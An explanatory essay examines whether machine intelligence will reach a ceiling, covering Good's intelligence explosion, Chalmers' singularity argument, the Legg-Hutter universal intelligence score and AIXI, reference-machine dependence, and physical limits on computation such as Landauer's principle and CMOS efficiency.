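# Will machine intelligence reach a ceiling? The arguments, and whether they depend on materialism

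## What it means to say that intelligence will reach a ceiling

A ceiling on intelligence is a level that some class of systems cannot exceed. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, some for machines only and some for anything that thinks. Much of the argument responds to the prediction that machines will design better machines until they are far more intelligent than humans. In this debate, intelligence usually means general intelligence, the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of tasks and environments, and observers judge it by what a system does. A superintelligence is far more capable than the most capable humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The dispute is over whether anything prevents machines from becoming superintelligent, and whether anything stops them from improving further if they do.

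The prediction comes from Irving John Good, a statistician and former colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he already expected that a good enough machine would start designing an even better one.

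B. V. Bowden remarked on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would not be worth the money, but he guessed that if engineers could build it at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice as much.

Good did not say where the process of machines designing better machines would stop. He wrote of the designs that later machines would produce, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, likewise says that his idea had more to do with the explosion's beginning than with its end or extent. A sequence can increase at every step and still never exceed a fixed number, so someone who believes in a ceiling can accept Good's claim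 that machines will design better machines and dispute only how far the improvement goes.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities.

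In the last step of the argument, Chalmers supposes that each later system exceeds its creator in intelligence by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeded its own. With enough generations, the systems will then reach any level of intelligence. This assumes what he calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligence. He regards this thesis as the most crucial assumption in the argument, and most reasons for believing in a ceiling above the human level are reasons to doubt it.

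### Four claims that share a name

People who say that intelligence will reach a ceiling may mean any of these:

1. No agent of any kind, biological or artificial, can pass a certain level.
2. Machines cannot pass a certain level, or the machines that one technology yields cannot, though other systems might.
3. Intelligence can keep growing, but past some point the extra intelligence achieves nothing more in the world.
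4. Growth becomes slower and slower, without any strict limit.

A universal ceiling would limit every agent. As a simple example, the computer scientist Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a world that contains only games of tic-tac-toe. Simple programs can learn to play perfectly, and nothing can play better than that, so intelligence in that world has an upper limit. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but the search is so large that real players can only get closer to it. Hutter suspects that the real world may resemble chess in this respect, because one idealised agent, AIXI, scores higher than all others on his mathematical definition of intelligence.

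Humans are agents, so a universal ceiling cannot lie below human intelligence, but it could lie just above it. Hutter doubts that people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, but says he cannot rule it out. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to come close to the highest possible intelligence so recently. Both views are judgements of plausibility rather than measurements.

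A ceiling on machines alone could lie anywhere, including below humans. J. R. Lucas placed it there in 1961, arguing that a theorem of Gödel's shows people to be more sophisticated than any machine. Ceilings on a single technology are more common and less dramatic. Chalmers gives the example of brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes on a computer. Once the copy is accurate, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent, so emulation by itself stops at the level of the original brain. Surgery or drugs might raise a brain above that level, though Chalmers expects biological speed and the brain's architecture to limit such improvements eventually.

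We can infer little from this about the next technology. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that he had never expected one method to be enough, and that more intelligent systems should find new ones. The answer is fair, but it depends on the designers being able to find those methods, which is the proportionality thesis again.

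The claim that achievement levels off while intelligence grows is about the returns to intelligence, or how much more an agent achieves for each further gain in its intelligence. An adult who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly will not win more games by becoming more intelligent. In that game the returns run out below the adult human level, and in other pursuits they might run out near it or far above it. The claim is consistent even if intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals, because general intelligence covers a wide range of possible environments, and an agent can improve across that range without achieving more in the one world it lives in.

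Prediction might reach such a plateau, since some events may be impossible to foresee at any level of intelligence. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) examines human expertise for limits on prediction and concludes that they are real but do little to restrict what AI could do in practice.

Slowing growth may or may not produce a ceiling. Chalmers imagines a 10% gain in intelligence that makes possible a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If every gain is half the one before, the total improvement approaches a limit of about 21%. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with 10% divided by the generation number each time, intelligence has no limit and eventually passes any level. However, it takes more than 600 generations to double the starting intelligence, and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to multiply it by a hundred. Someone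 living through such a process could not easily tell it from a ceiling.

Saturation is the usual word for this flattening, whether it happens because intelligence is nearing a real ceiling or because each further gain is coming to require too many resources. It can happen at any level of intelligence, including below human level.

### Which obstacles are ceilings

Chalmers sorts whatever might prevent an intelligence explosion into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. Only some of these concern ceilings.

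Chalmers lists three structural obstacles. There may be no room left above human intelligence ("limits in intelligence space"), humans may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves even though such things are possible ("failure of takeoff"), or each gain in intelligence may produce a smaller one ("diminishing returns"). The first is a universal ceiling, and the second is a ceiling on what humans can make. The third is saturation, though Chalmers means only the returns to intelligence used to design more intelligence, not the returns to intelligence in the world at large. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

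Chalmers also discusses the worry that the method of making small improvements will reach a ceiling at a local maximum, a design that no small change makes better even though much better designs exist. He thinks such dead ends are less likely when a design can be varied in very many ways, and he points out that a designer can sometimes spot a promising design quite unlike the current one and switch to it directly.

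A correlation obstacle arises when one ability improves rapidly but the abilities people care about do not improve with it. Machines might keep getting better at programming while barely improving at science or at making peace. Intelligence as such would not have reached a limit, but for someone hoping for scientific advances, the result would be much the same as if it had.

Manifestation obstacles, such as a nuclear war, a legal ban, or a machine that prefers not to build its successor, could halt progress at any point without lowering the level of intelligence that is possible. Chalmers admits that resource shortages are hard to classify, because a lack of energy may keep a system from using an ability or may mean that the system never had it. He believes the most likely obstacles are motivational, meaning that people or machines choose not to go on. If he is right, a halt in progress would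 be weak evidence for a ceiling until someone had ruled out a decision to stop.

### Speed and intelligence

Predictions of runaway machine intelligence often rely on computers getting faster, but a faster computer is not obviously more intelligent. Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence.

Hutter uses a simulated world to argue that speeding up a mind does not by itself make it more intelligent. If the simulation's operators speed up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing and behave exactly as before. To someone outside they live faster, but they are no cleverer. Similarly, if two programs give the same output for every input and one runs faster, it is hard to say why the faster one should count as more intelligent.

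But if an agent speeds up and its environment doesn't, the agent has longer to think before each decision, which in chess can be enough to produce better moves. Hutter adds that extra computing power helps only if the agent's decision procedure uses it well, and that many procedures level off on realistic problems however much computing power they get. He concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. But Chalmers, in his reply to critics, thinks one can separate gains in speed from gains in algorithms reasonably well, and then simply decide which of them to call intelligence.

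A ceiling on intelligence in the strict sense would do little by itself to reassure someone who worries about powerful machines. Chalmers asks what would follow if humans were already close to the best possible algorithms. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, or about 158 million seconds. This being would be many levels beyond any person, even if its algorithms were no better than human ones.

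The literal notion of a "singularity", in which some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time, also depends on speed. Suppose that machines double their own speed every two years of their subjective working time. On an ordinary clock, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months, so the total never exceeds four years. Chalmers combines this with a 10% gain in intelligence per generation, which would send both speed and intelligence past every finite level within four years. He acknowledges that the laws of physics do not allow this, and suggests only that machines might approach the physical limits quickly. He sees no sign that human thought is near those limits.

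### Whether there is one scale to have a ceiling on

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a quantity that a system has more or less of, as the discussion so far has assumed. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, build on work by Susan Schneider to argue against what they call the linear model. They accept that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they object to reducing it to a single score. To produce such a score, someone has to divide cognition into types of task, weight each type, measure performance on each and combine the results. Each step allows several reasonable choices, so a machine that scores 3.56 on one scheme may score very differently on another that is about as plausible.

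For humans this may not matter much, if people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel have doubts even about that. It matters more for machines, because they expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Even within a single domain, they expect it to be capable of doing brilliant work and then making a mistake few people would make. An image classifier that recognises objects under a huge range of conditions may still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare this to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Language models can now get high scores on IQ tests, but by the same reasoning, a high score does not establish that a model has broad ability.

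If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, "intelligence will reach a ceiling" has no definite meaning until the speaker says which tasks count and for how much. Particular skills can still have ceilings, as tic-tac-toe does, where perfect play cannot be improved. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that humans will keep some advantages for as long as their architecture differs from that of machines. This seems to go further than the argument about scales supports. A machine that outdid humans at every task would rank above them under any weighting, so the lack of a natural scale matters only while humans are still better at some tasks. How long that lasts depends on what machines become able to do, which cannot be settled by analyzing the word "intelligence".

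People who agree on which of two systems is more intelligent can still disagree about how much more intelligent it is. In Hutter's chess example, perfect play scores 1 and a program's score, I, rises towards that ceiling. If each score is replaced with 1/(1 − I), the same program, making the same moves, has a score that rises towards infinity. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, because a program at 0.999 plays almost as well as a perfect one. Chalmers makes the converse point that for almost any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it does not. He asks only that the measure fit ordinary judgements of who is much more intelligent than whom, which is reasonable but imprecise. An argument for a ceiling shows little if it rests only on a number being finite.

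Sixteen years before Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote, Chalmers showed how his argument could use specific capacities instead of a general measure of intelligence. It needs a capacity G such that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more of it. It also needs a capacity H that people care about and that eventually rises if G rises enough. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If humans can build a system with 1.1 times their own G, and each generation can do the same, then G after n generations is at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level. It passes a hundred times that level at generation 49. The argument needs this process to continue for long enough, but not forever.

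This answers a good part of the objection. The argument does not use a total score for intelligence, and an odd failure with strawberries will not stop a machine from writing better software. Programming is a bundle of skills, though, so a critic could ask again how to measure G. The argument is weaker where it links G to H. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, as strange intelligence would lead one to expect, and Chalmers calls the strength of these correlations "a substantive open question".

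### Views about the mind

Some arguments for a ceiling on machine intelligence depend on views about what minds are. These views are easy to confuse, and people who reject one often assume they have rejected the rest.

Materialism, or physicalism, is the view that everything concrete, minds included, is physical. Mechanism is the view that the brain is a system of law-governed parts whose behaviour engineers could in principle reproduce. Chalmers relies on mechanism in his main argument for human-level AI. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will behave as intelligently as the original.

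The computability thesis makes the more specific claim that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could simulate every physical process, including those in the brain. Hutter assumes this throughout his paper but says it is seldom essential. Mechanism can be true even if the computability thesis is false. As Chalmers reads him, the physicist Roger Penrose believes the brain is a mechanical system that relies on quantum processes no algorithm captures.

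Measuring intelligence by behaviour does not require any particular view of the mind. Chalmers stipulates that intelligence means physical outputs and dispositions to produce them. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a perfect imitation of human behaviour might lack a mind or true intelligence. Chalmers disagrees, but he can set the dispute aside because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

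Dualists deny materialism, but they disagree about whether anything non-physical affects behaviour, which is the question that matters most for machines. Interactionist dualists hold that the mind is partly non-physical and that this part changes what the brain and body do, so a machine made only of physical parts might lack something that human behaviour depends on. Property dualists hold that consciousness is a non-physical property of physical systems, and on many versions of this view those systems behave exactly as a materialist would expect. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness and still thinks that superintelligent machines are likely if nothing prevents them. Daniel Dennett found this combination puzzling. Chalmers replied that whether silicon can support consciousness is a separate question from how consciousness relates to whatever supports it.

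A thought experiment that Chalmers first published in 1990 shows how independent these views can be of each other. In a computer simulation, one program runs the landscape and the creatures' bodies, and a second program does the creatures' thinking and steers their bodies. Scientists inside the simulation study its physics thoroughly, open skulls, and find no brain driving anyone's behaviour. They conclude that their minds lie outside the physical world and act on it. This is interactionist dualism, and they are right about the world they can examine. Yet their thinking is a computer program, so it follows laws, a Turing machine could run it, and a programmer outside the simulation could copy or improve it.

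A materialist can accept all of this, since the computer that runs the simulation may itself be an ordinary physical object. Chalmers observes that even if something outside physics steers human behaviour, engineers might still be able to emulate it or create it artificially. Anyone who argues from a non-physical mind to a ceiling on machine intelligence therefore needs the further premise that engineers can do neither.

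## The mathematical case for a most intelligent agent

Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy, and many other games have one for the same reason. A game lasts at most nine moves, so the players can fill the board in at most 9! = 362,880 orders. A procedure called minimax search marks every finished board as a win, a draw or a loss, then works backwards, giving each position the value of the best available move, assuming the opponent also plays as well as possible. When it gets back to the empty board, it has produced a strategy that never loses.

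The same procedure would play chess perfectly if anyone could finish the search. Hutter suggests that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. He adds that it is easy to invent games for which all the matter in the accessible universe would not be enough. A ceiling can therefore exist even if nothing ever reaches it.

Hutter's claim that nothing can improve on perfect play in tic-tac-toe is true against a perfect opponent. But several strategies never lose, and those that set traps win more often against a careless opponent. The best strategy therefore depends on which opponents it faces and how often. Even in tic-tac-toe, there is a single best player only after someone chooses a set of situations and how much each one counts.

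### A score for every agent

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew up such a list for intelligence in general. They started from the ability to achieve goals in many environments, which they took to be the common core of psychologists' definitions. To make this exact, they treated every game, exam or problem as an exchange of signals. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but because anything can trigger the reward, this covers every kind of goal.

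The agent's score is its average performance over all environments, with simple ones counting for more. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a version that amounts to this:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν), summed over every environment ν

- π is the agent, or more exactly its policy, the rule that fixes what it does after every possible history.
- ν is an environment. The sum includes, roughly speaking, every environment that a computer program could simulate.
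- V(π, ν) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment over its lifetime. Later rewards count for less, and the total always lies between 0 and 1.
- K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on some chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(ν)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, and all the weights together add up to at most 1.

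*Universal Intelligence* gives the example of the Two Coins Game. Someone tosses two coins each round, and the player guesses whether none, one or both will land heads, earning a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that the world contains only three versions of this game, that their shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, and that play lasts long enough that the opening rounds hardly matter. One agent always guesses one head, and the other guesses the number of heads that came up in the previous round.

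| Game | Weight | Always guesses one | Copies the last result | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coins always land heads | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both coins are fair | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| One head and two heads alternate | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.19** | **0.59** | **0.75** |

Copying does worse than always guessing one when the coins are fair, because two successive results match with probability (1/4)² + (1/2)² + (1/4)² = 3/8. It also fails completely in the alternating game. But it wins every round when the coins always land heads, and that game has the most weight, so the copying agent gets the higher score.

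No agent can score more than 0.75 here. An agent would reach that score by spending a few rounds working out which game it was in and then playing that game's best strategy. A more intelligent agent would score no higher, because no agent can predict a fair coin.

### Why there is a highest score

The real sum runs over infinitely many environments, but no V exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, so no score can exceed 1. This bound depends on the limit on rewards. Without that limit, there could be an environment where the agent names a whole number and receives that many points. A larger number would always score higher, so there would be no best agent.

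Limiting the rewards does not guarantee a best answer. If naming the number n earned 1 − 1/n points, every reward would be below 1, but a larger number would always earn more. Leike and Hutter exclude such cases by assuming that an agent has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions, and that rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing. There are then only finitely many ways to play the first k rounds, and later rounds matter as little as one likes if k is large enough. Under these assumptions, a best policy always exists.

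That policy is AIXI, which Hutter had described in 2000. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with the weights above as initial probabilities. After each observation it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and it always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. The score is a weighted average over environments, and AIXI ranks first by construction because it maximises that average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, notes that other agents may earn more in a particular environment, but none can have a higher expected reward when all environments are averaged with these weights.

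AIXI's score is still below 1. Whatever the agent does, one computable environment never gives any reward and another always gives full reward. Leike and Hutter call these hell and heaven. Both have some weight in the score, so every agent's score lies strictly between 0 and 1.

No machine can be AIXI, because working out its expectations would require knowing what every possible program eventually does, and Turing proved that no general method can tell even which programs stop. So no computable policy attains the maximum. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not even "limit computable", meaning that no procedure that keeps revising its answers is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choices. Such a procedure does exist for an agent that falls short of AIXI by some small fixed margin, though in general nobody running it could tell when it had settled.

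Computable agents can nevertheless score as close to AIXI as anyone likes. An agent can follow a table of AIXI's moves for the first k rounds and then do anything. If each round counts for 99% as much as the one before, 459 rounds are enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. But even with only two possible perceptions per round, the table needs about 10¹³⁸ entries, and no general method exists for filling them in.

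There is therefore no most intelligent machine. Machines can get arbitrarily close to the maximum score but never reach it, so for every machine there is another that scores higher. If memory and energy were unlimited, Good's sequence of machines designing better machines could continue forever below this ceiling.

### What a ceiling means when the scale is a choice

Hutter's transformation 1/(1 − I) made a chess program's approach to perfect play look like a climb to infinity. Applied to the Legg-Hutter score Υ, it stays finite because the maximum score is below 1. In the coin games, the best agent scores 0.75, which becomes 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. Using 1/(0.75 − Υ) instead would make the result go to infinity as Υ approaches 0.75.

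Engineers routinely use the transformed scale, although Hutter thinks the original is more natural. If I is the share of tasks that a system gets right, 1/(1 − I) is the average number of tasks up to and including its first mistake, which is 100 at 99% reliability and 1,000 at 99.9%. Airline passengers care a great deal whether a control system fails once in a thousand flights or once in a million, yet that difference is less than 0.001 on the original scale. Hutter concedes that in a society of agents all close to AIXI, a tiny lead in score might decide which of them survived, much as fractions of a second decide races.

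The Oxford researcher Toby Ord uses the same pair of measures to sort real infinities from artificial ones. Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and that physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates. A system's time between failures can go to infinity in the same harmless way when its reliability reaches 100%. Ord says that the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, behaves somewhat like this. It measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long people need to do them. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

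Taking the logarithm of a measure changes how fast it grows, but not whether it has a ceiling. Chess players' Elo ratings, for example, are logarithms of a more basic strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. So a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly by its rating and exponentially by its strength, though both describe the same games. Ord points out that if a quantity grows past every finite level by some date, its logarithm does too. Chalmers is right that an explosion can vanish on a logarithmic scale, but the steady growth that replaces it still has no ceiling. To create or remove a ceiling, a rescaling has to map an infinite range to a finite one, or the reverse, as Hutter's does.

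Chalmers suggests that part of the problem goes away if superintelligence means some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. That definition does not work with the Legg-Hutter score. Leike and Hutter mention a natural way to make the weights symmetrical, under which an agent that chooses its actions at random scores 1/2. Every agent scores below 1, so with these weights none could be twice as intelligent as the random one. The score may rank agents well, but its ratios cannot be what people mean when they say that one mind is many times more intelligent than another.

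AIXI ranks first on every scale that keeps agents in the same order, so it is a ceiling regardless of units, in the sense that no agent ranks above it. How far other agents fall below AIXI does depend on the scale, and so does whether progress towards it looks like a plateau or an explosion. Among machines alone, the ranking has no top and so gives no ceiling. Anyone who calls machine intelligence bounded is therefore relying on a particular scale or on a comparison with AIXI, which no one can build.

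### The choice of reference machine

The ranking also depends on the choice of reference machine, because a program's length depends on the computer that runs it, and a different machine therefore gives the environments different weights. Suppose that on another machine the alternating coin game needs only 1 bit and the always-heads game needs 3. The agent that always guesses one now scores 0.38 and the copying agent scores 0.22, which reverses their ranking even though both play as before.

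Theorists can often ignore the choice of universal computer. Any universal computer can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine changes K by no more than a constant. A system that only makes predictions will therefore make only a limited number of extra mistakes. Leike and Hutter showed that no such limit holds for an agent like AIXI, which has to act.

Leike and Hutter's proof can start from any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but permanently stops giving reward if it does anything else. Then they choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all of the weight, which they call a dogmatic prior. AIXI on that machine will do nothing unless it expects almost no reward from continuing. While it does nothing, it can't learn whether acting would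 really end its rewards.

It follows that AIXI built with one machine's weights can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with another's. Conversely, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a machine chosen to suit it. For agents with a finite lifetime, this holds for every policy, computable or not, so whatever a person does over a lifetime, however foolish, AIXI would have done the same on some reference machine.

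Without weights, a policy can be called optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets this definition, because for any policy and any rival, some environment gives the policy full reward and the rival none from the moment their actions first differ.

The obvious objection is that these reference machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has managed to say what makes a machine natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define this by how easily machines simulate one another, but the approach turned out to have no solution. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine raises the same problem, because someone must choose the standard. Contrived machines can also be fairly close to ordinary ones. For example, the machine that makes AIXI obey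 whenever it expects a reward above 0.01 can run an ordinary machine's programs with at most 7 extra bits.

The argument for a ceiling still holds, but it is weaker than it first seemed. On every reference machine there is a highest score, which is below 1 and which no computable agent attains. But the mathematics does not determine which agent has that score or how far any other agent is from it. Similarly, any exam with a maximum mark and fixed weights for the questions has a best way to sit it. Nobody can deduce from this either that machines will stop near the human level or that there is a great deal of room above it.

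### How near the maximum humans are

Hutter doubts that humans are near the top, based on a comparison with animals. He argues that people are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, and that dogs are more intelligent than worms, even if nobody can say exactly why. He knows of no good argument that the series should stop close to us, so he finds it plausible that machines could do better than people on a wider range of problems. He leaves open whether that would deserve to be called an explosion. The extrapolation is sensible, but it doesn't use the score, and could hardly do so because the score is incomputable.

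He leaves the opposite view open because behaviour once dismissed as irrational often looks rational when one considers the right goal. But almost anyone can look close to optimal if the goal is chosen to fit what they did, which is roughly how Leike and Hutter made doing nothing count as success. Such behaviour is evidence of rationality only if the goal is known independently of it.

Genewein and colleagues put AIXI at the upper end of a continuum of machine intelligence. Lower down is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is well above that. Their example is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. Increasingly powerful superintelligences could then approximate AIXI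 from below. They say they do not use the Legg-Hutter score literally, which is sensible because the score does not always produce a continuum. Leike and Hutter constructed a case in which an agent's first action almost certainly leads to "heaven" (maximum reward forever) or "hell" (minimum reward forever), so no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

They also think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. Their reasons have little to do with AIXI: digital systems can run faster, hold more in memory, copy themselves perfectly and share what they learn, and all these advantages grow with computing power. The report uses AIXI to describe the upper limit of intelligence.

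The report acknowledges weaknesses in the ideal. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot be part of any of the computable worlds it considers, and it cannot properly reason about a world that contains it or another agent like it. Average performance over all computable worlds may also be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in this one. The report says that theorists often consider the choice of reference machine irrelevant in the limit, but that it may matter in practice, and that the remedy may be to train on as much data from interesting sources as possible. The 2015 theorems justify a stronger warning, because more data will correct an agent's mistaken beliefs about what it observes, but a dogmatic agent's mistakes are about actions it never tries.

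Getting anywhere near AIXI would take a great deal of computing power in any case. According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal gain in intelligence. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could end well below the limits of intelligence itself, and warns that writers on the subject sometimes assume it would stop only there. In his view, it could end at the best that a given quantity of matter and energy can do, at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or for lack of training data.

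## Physical limits on thinking machines, and how far away they are

Machines could keep getting closer to AIXI's score if memory and energy were unlimited. But a real machine has finite mass, volume and power, and each of these limits what it can compute. Physicists can calculate these limits without knowing how future computers will work. Most of the limits are so far above what today's machines can do that something else would probably stop progress first.

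### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

The MIT researcher Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that only operations that lose information have to give off heat. Rolf Landauer found this rule, which corrected John von Neumann's guess in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount of heat. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone can work out the input from the output, and there is no minimum energy for it. AND loses information because it outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Resetting a bit to 0 also loses information, because the result is the same whatever the bit was before.

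The lost information has to go somewhere, because the laws of motion never turn two different physical states into the same one. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum for each lost bit is

E = k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026), a paper about future communication networks, notes that experiments have verified the principle and that current processors use far more energy than it requires. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at this price would pay for 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

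A computer that never lost information could avoid this energy loss. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible operations, which lose no information, are enough for any computation. Such a computer recovers the energy it uses for each operation, and engineers have built circuits of this kind that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. But computers make errors, and erasing the wrong bits uses energy at Landauer's rate, so Lloyd expects every real computer to give off some heat.

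### What 20 watts buys in a brain and in a chip

People usually measure brains and computers in arithmetic operations, and one operation can lose many bits. Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) considers an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one. This loses at least 8 bits, rounded up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 10 bits per operation, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

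Real chips use much more energy per operation than Landauer's minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient chips could become while still using CMOS, the technology in nearly all processors. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps 30 of them switch during each multiplication. Each switch takes roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, because with less energy, heat could flip the bit. Charging the wires between transistors also uses energy, probably more than the transistors themselves in modern chips. Processors need further transistors for control and for other kinds of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, though a 16-bit multiplier alone might need only 4,800.

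Their central estimate for the best possible CMOS chip is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of five in either direction. After adjusting for precision, such a chip would be about 200 times as efficient as the H100. The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years. Even then, each 4-bit operation would use about 74,000 times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

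The table compares what 20 watts buys. The numbers have different precisions, from 4 bits to 64, so only large differences mean much.

| System | Operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| Chips in use in 2025, from Forethought's round figure | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Human brain, low estimate | 10¹⁵ |
| Best possible CMOS chip, according to Ho and colleagues | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Human brain, high estimate | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
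| Landauer's limit, at 10 erasures per operation | 7 × 10²⁰ |

The low estimate for the brain comes from dividing Forethought's figure of 10²⁴ operations for a lifetime of learning by about 30 years. The high estimate comes from *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which puts the brain's maximum at 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. It assumes that each operation erases 128 bits, as if the brain did arithmetic with 64-bit numbers, and concludes that the brain needs at least 2.37 watts. Since the brain uses only about 3 watts for computing and communication, it would be almost as efficient as an irreversible computer can be.

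That conclusion depends heavily on the 128-bit figure. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the brain works at a precision closer to 4 bits, which would reduce the minimum power by a factor of 16, to 0.15 watts. With the low estimate of the brain's computation and 10 erasures per operation, the minimum is about 30 microwatts, and the brain uses 100,000 times as much. So nobody can yet say whether the brain is close to Landauer's limit or very far from it, or whether a CMOS chip could ever match the brain's energy efficiency. Current chips are certainly far from the limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on this scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

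### Speed, memory and distance

Landauer's principle concerns the energy a computation uses up. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin found that the energy a computer contains limits its speed. To flip a bit, a physical system has to move to a clearly distinguishable state. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to do this, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer with that energy can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Hans Bremermann had proposed similar limits earlier, and the speed limit is often named after him, though Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

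Lloyd applied the formula to a one-kilogram computer. Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (E = mc²), enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one runs more slowly. This "ultimate laptop" would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. For a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each of those operations erased a bit at room temperature, the computer would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts. Unless computers become almost perfectly reversible, power and cooling will constrain them long before the speed limit does.

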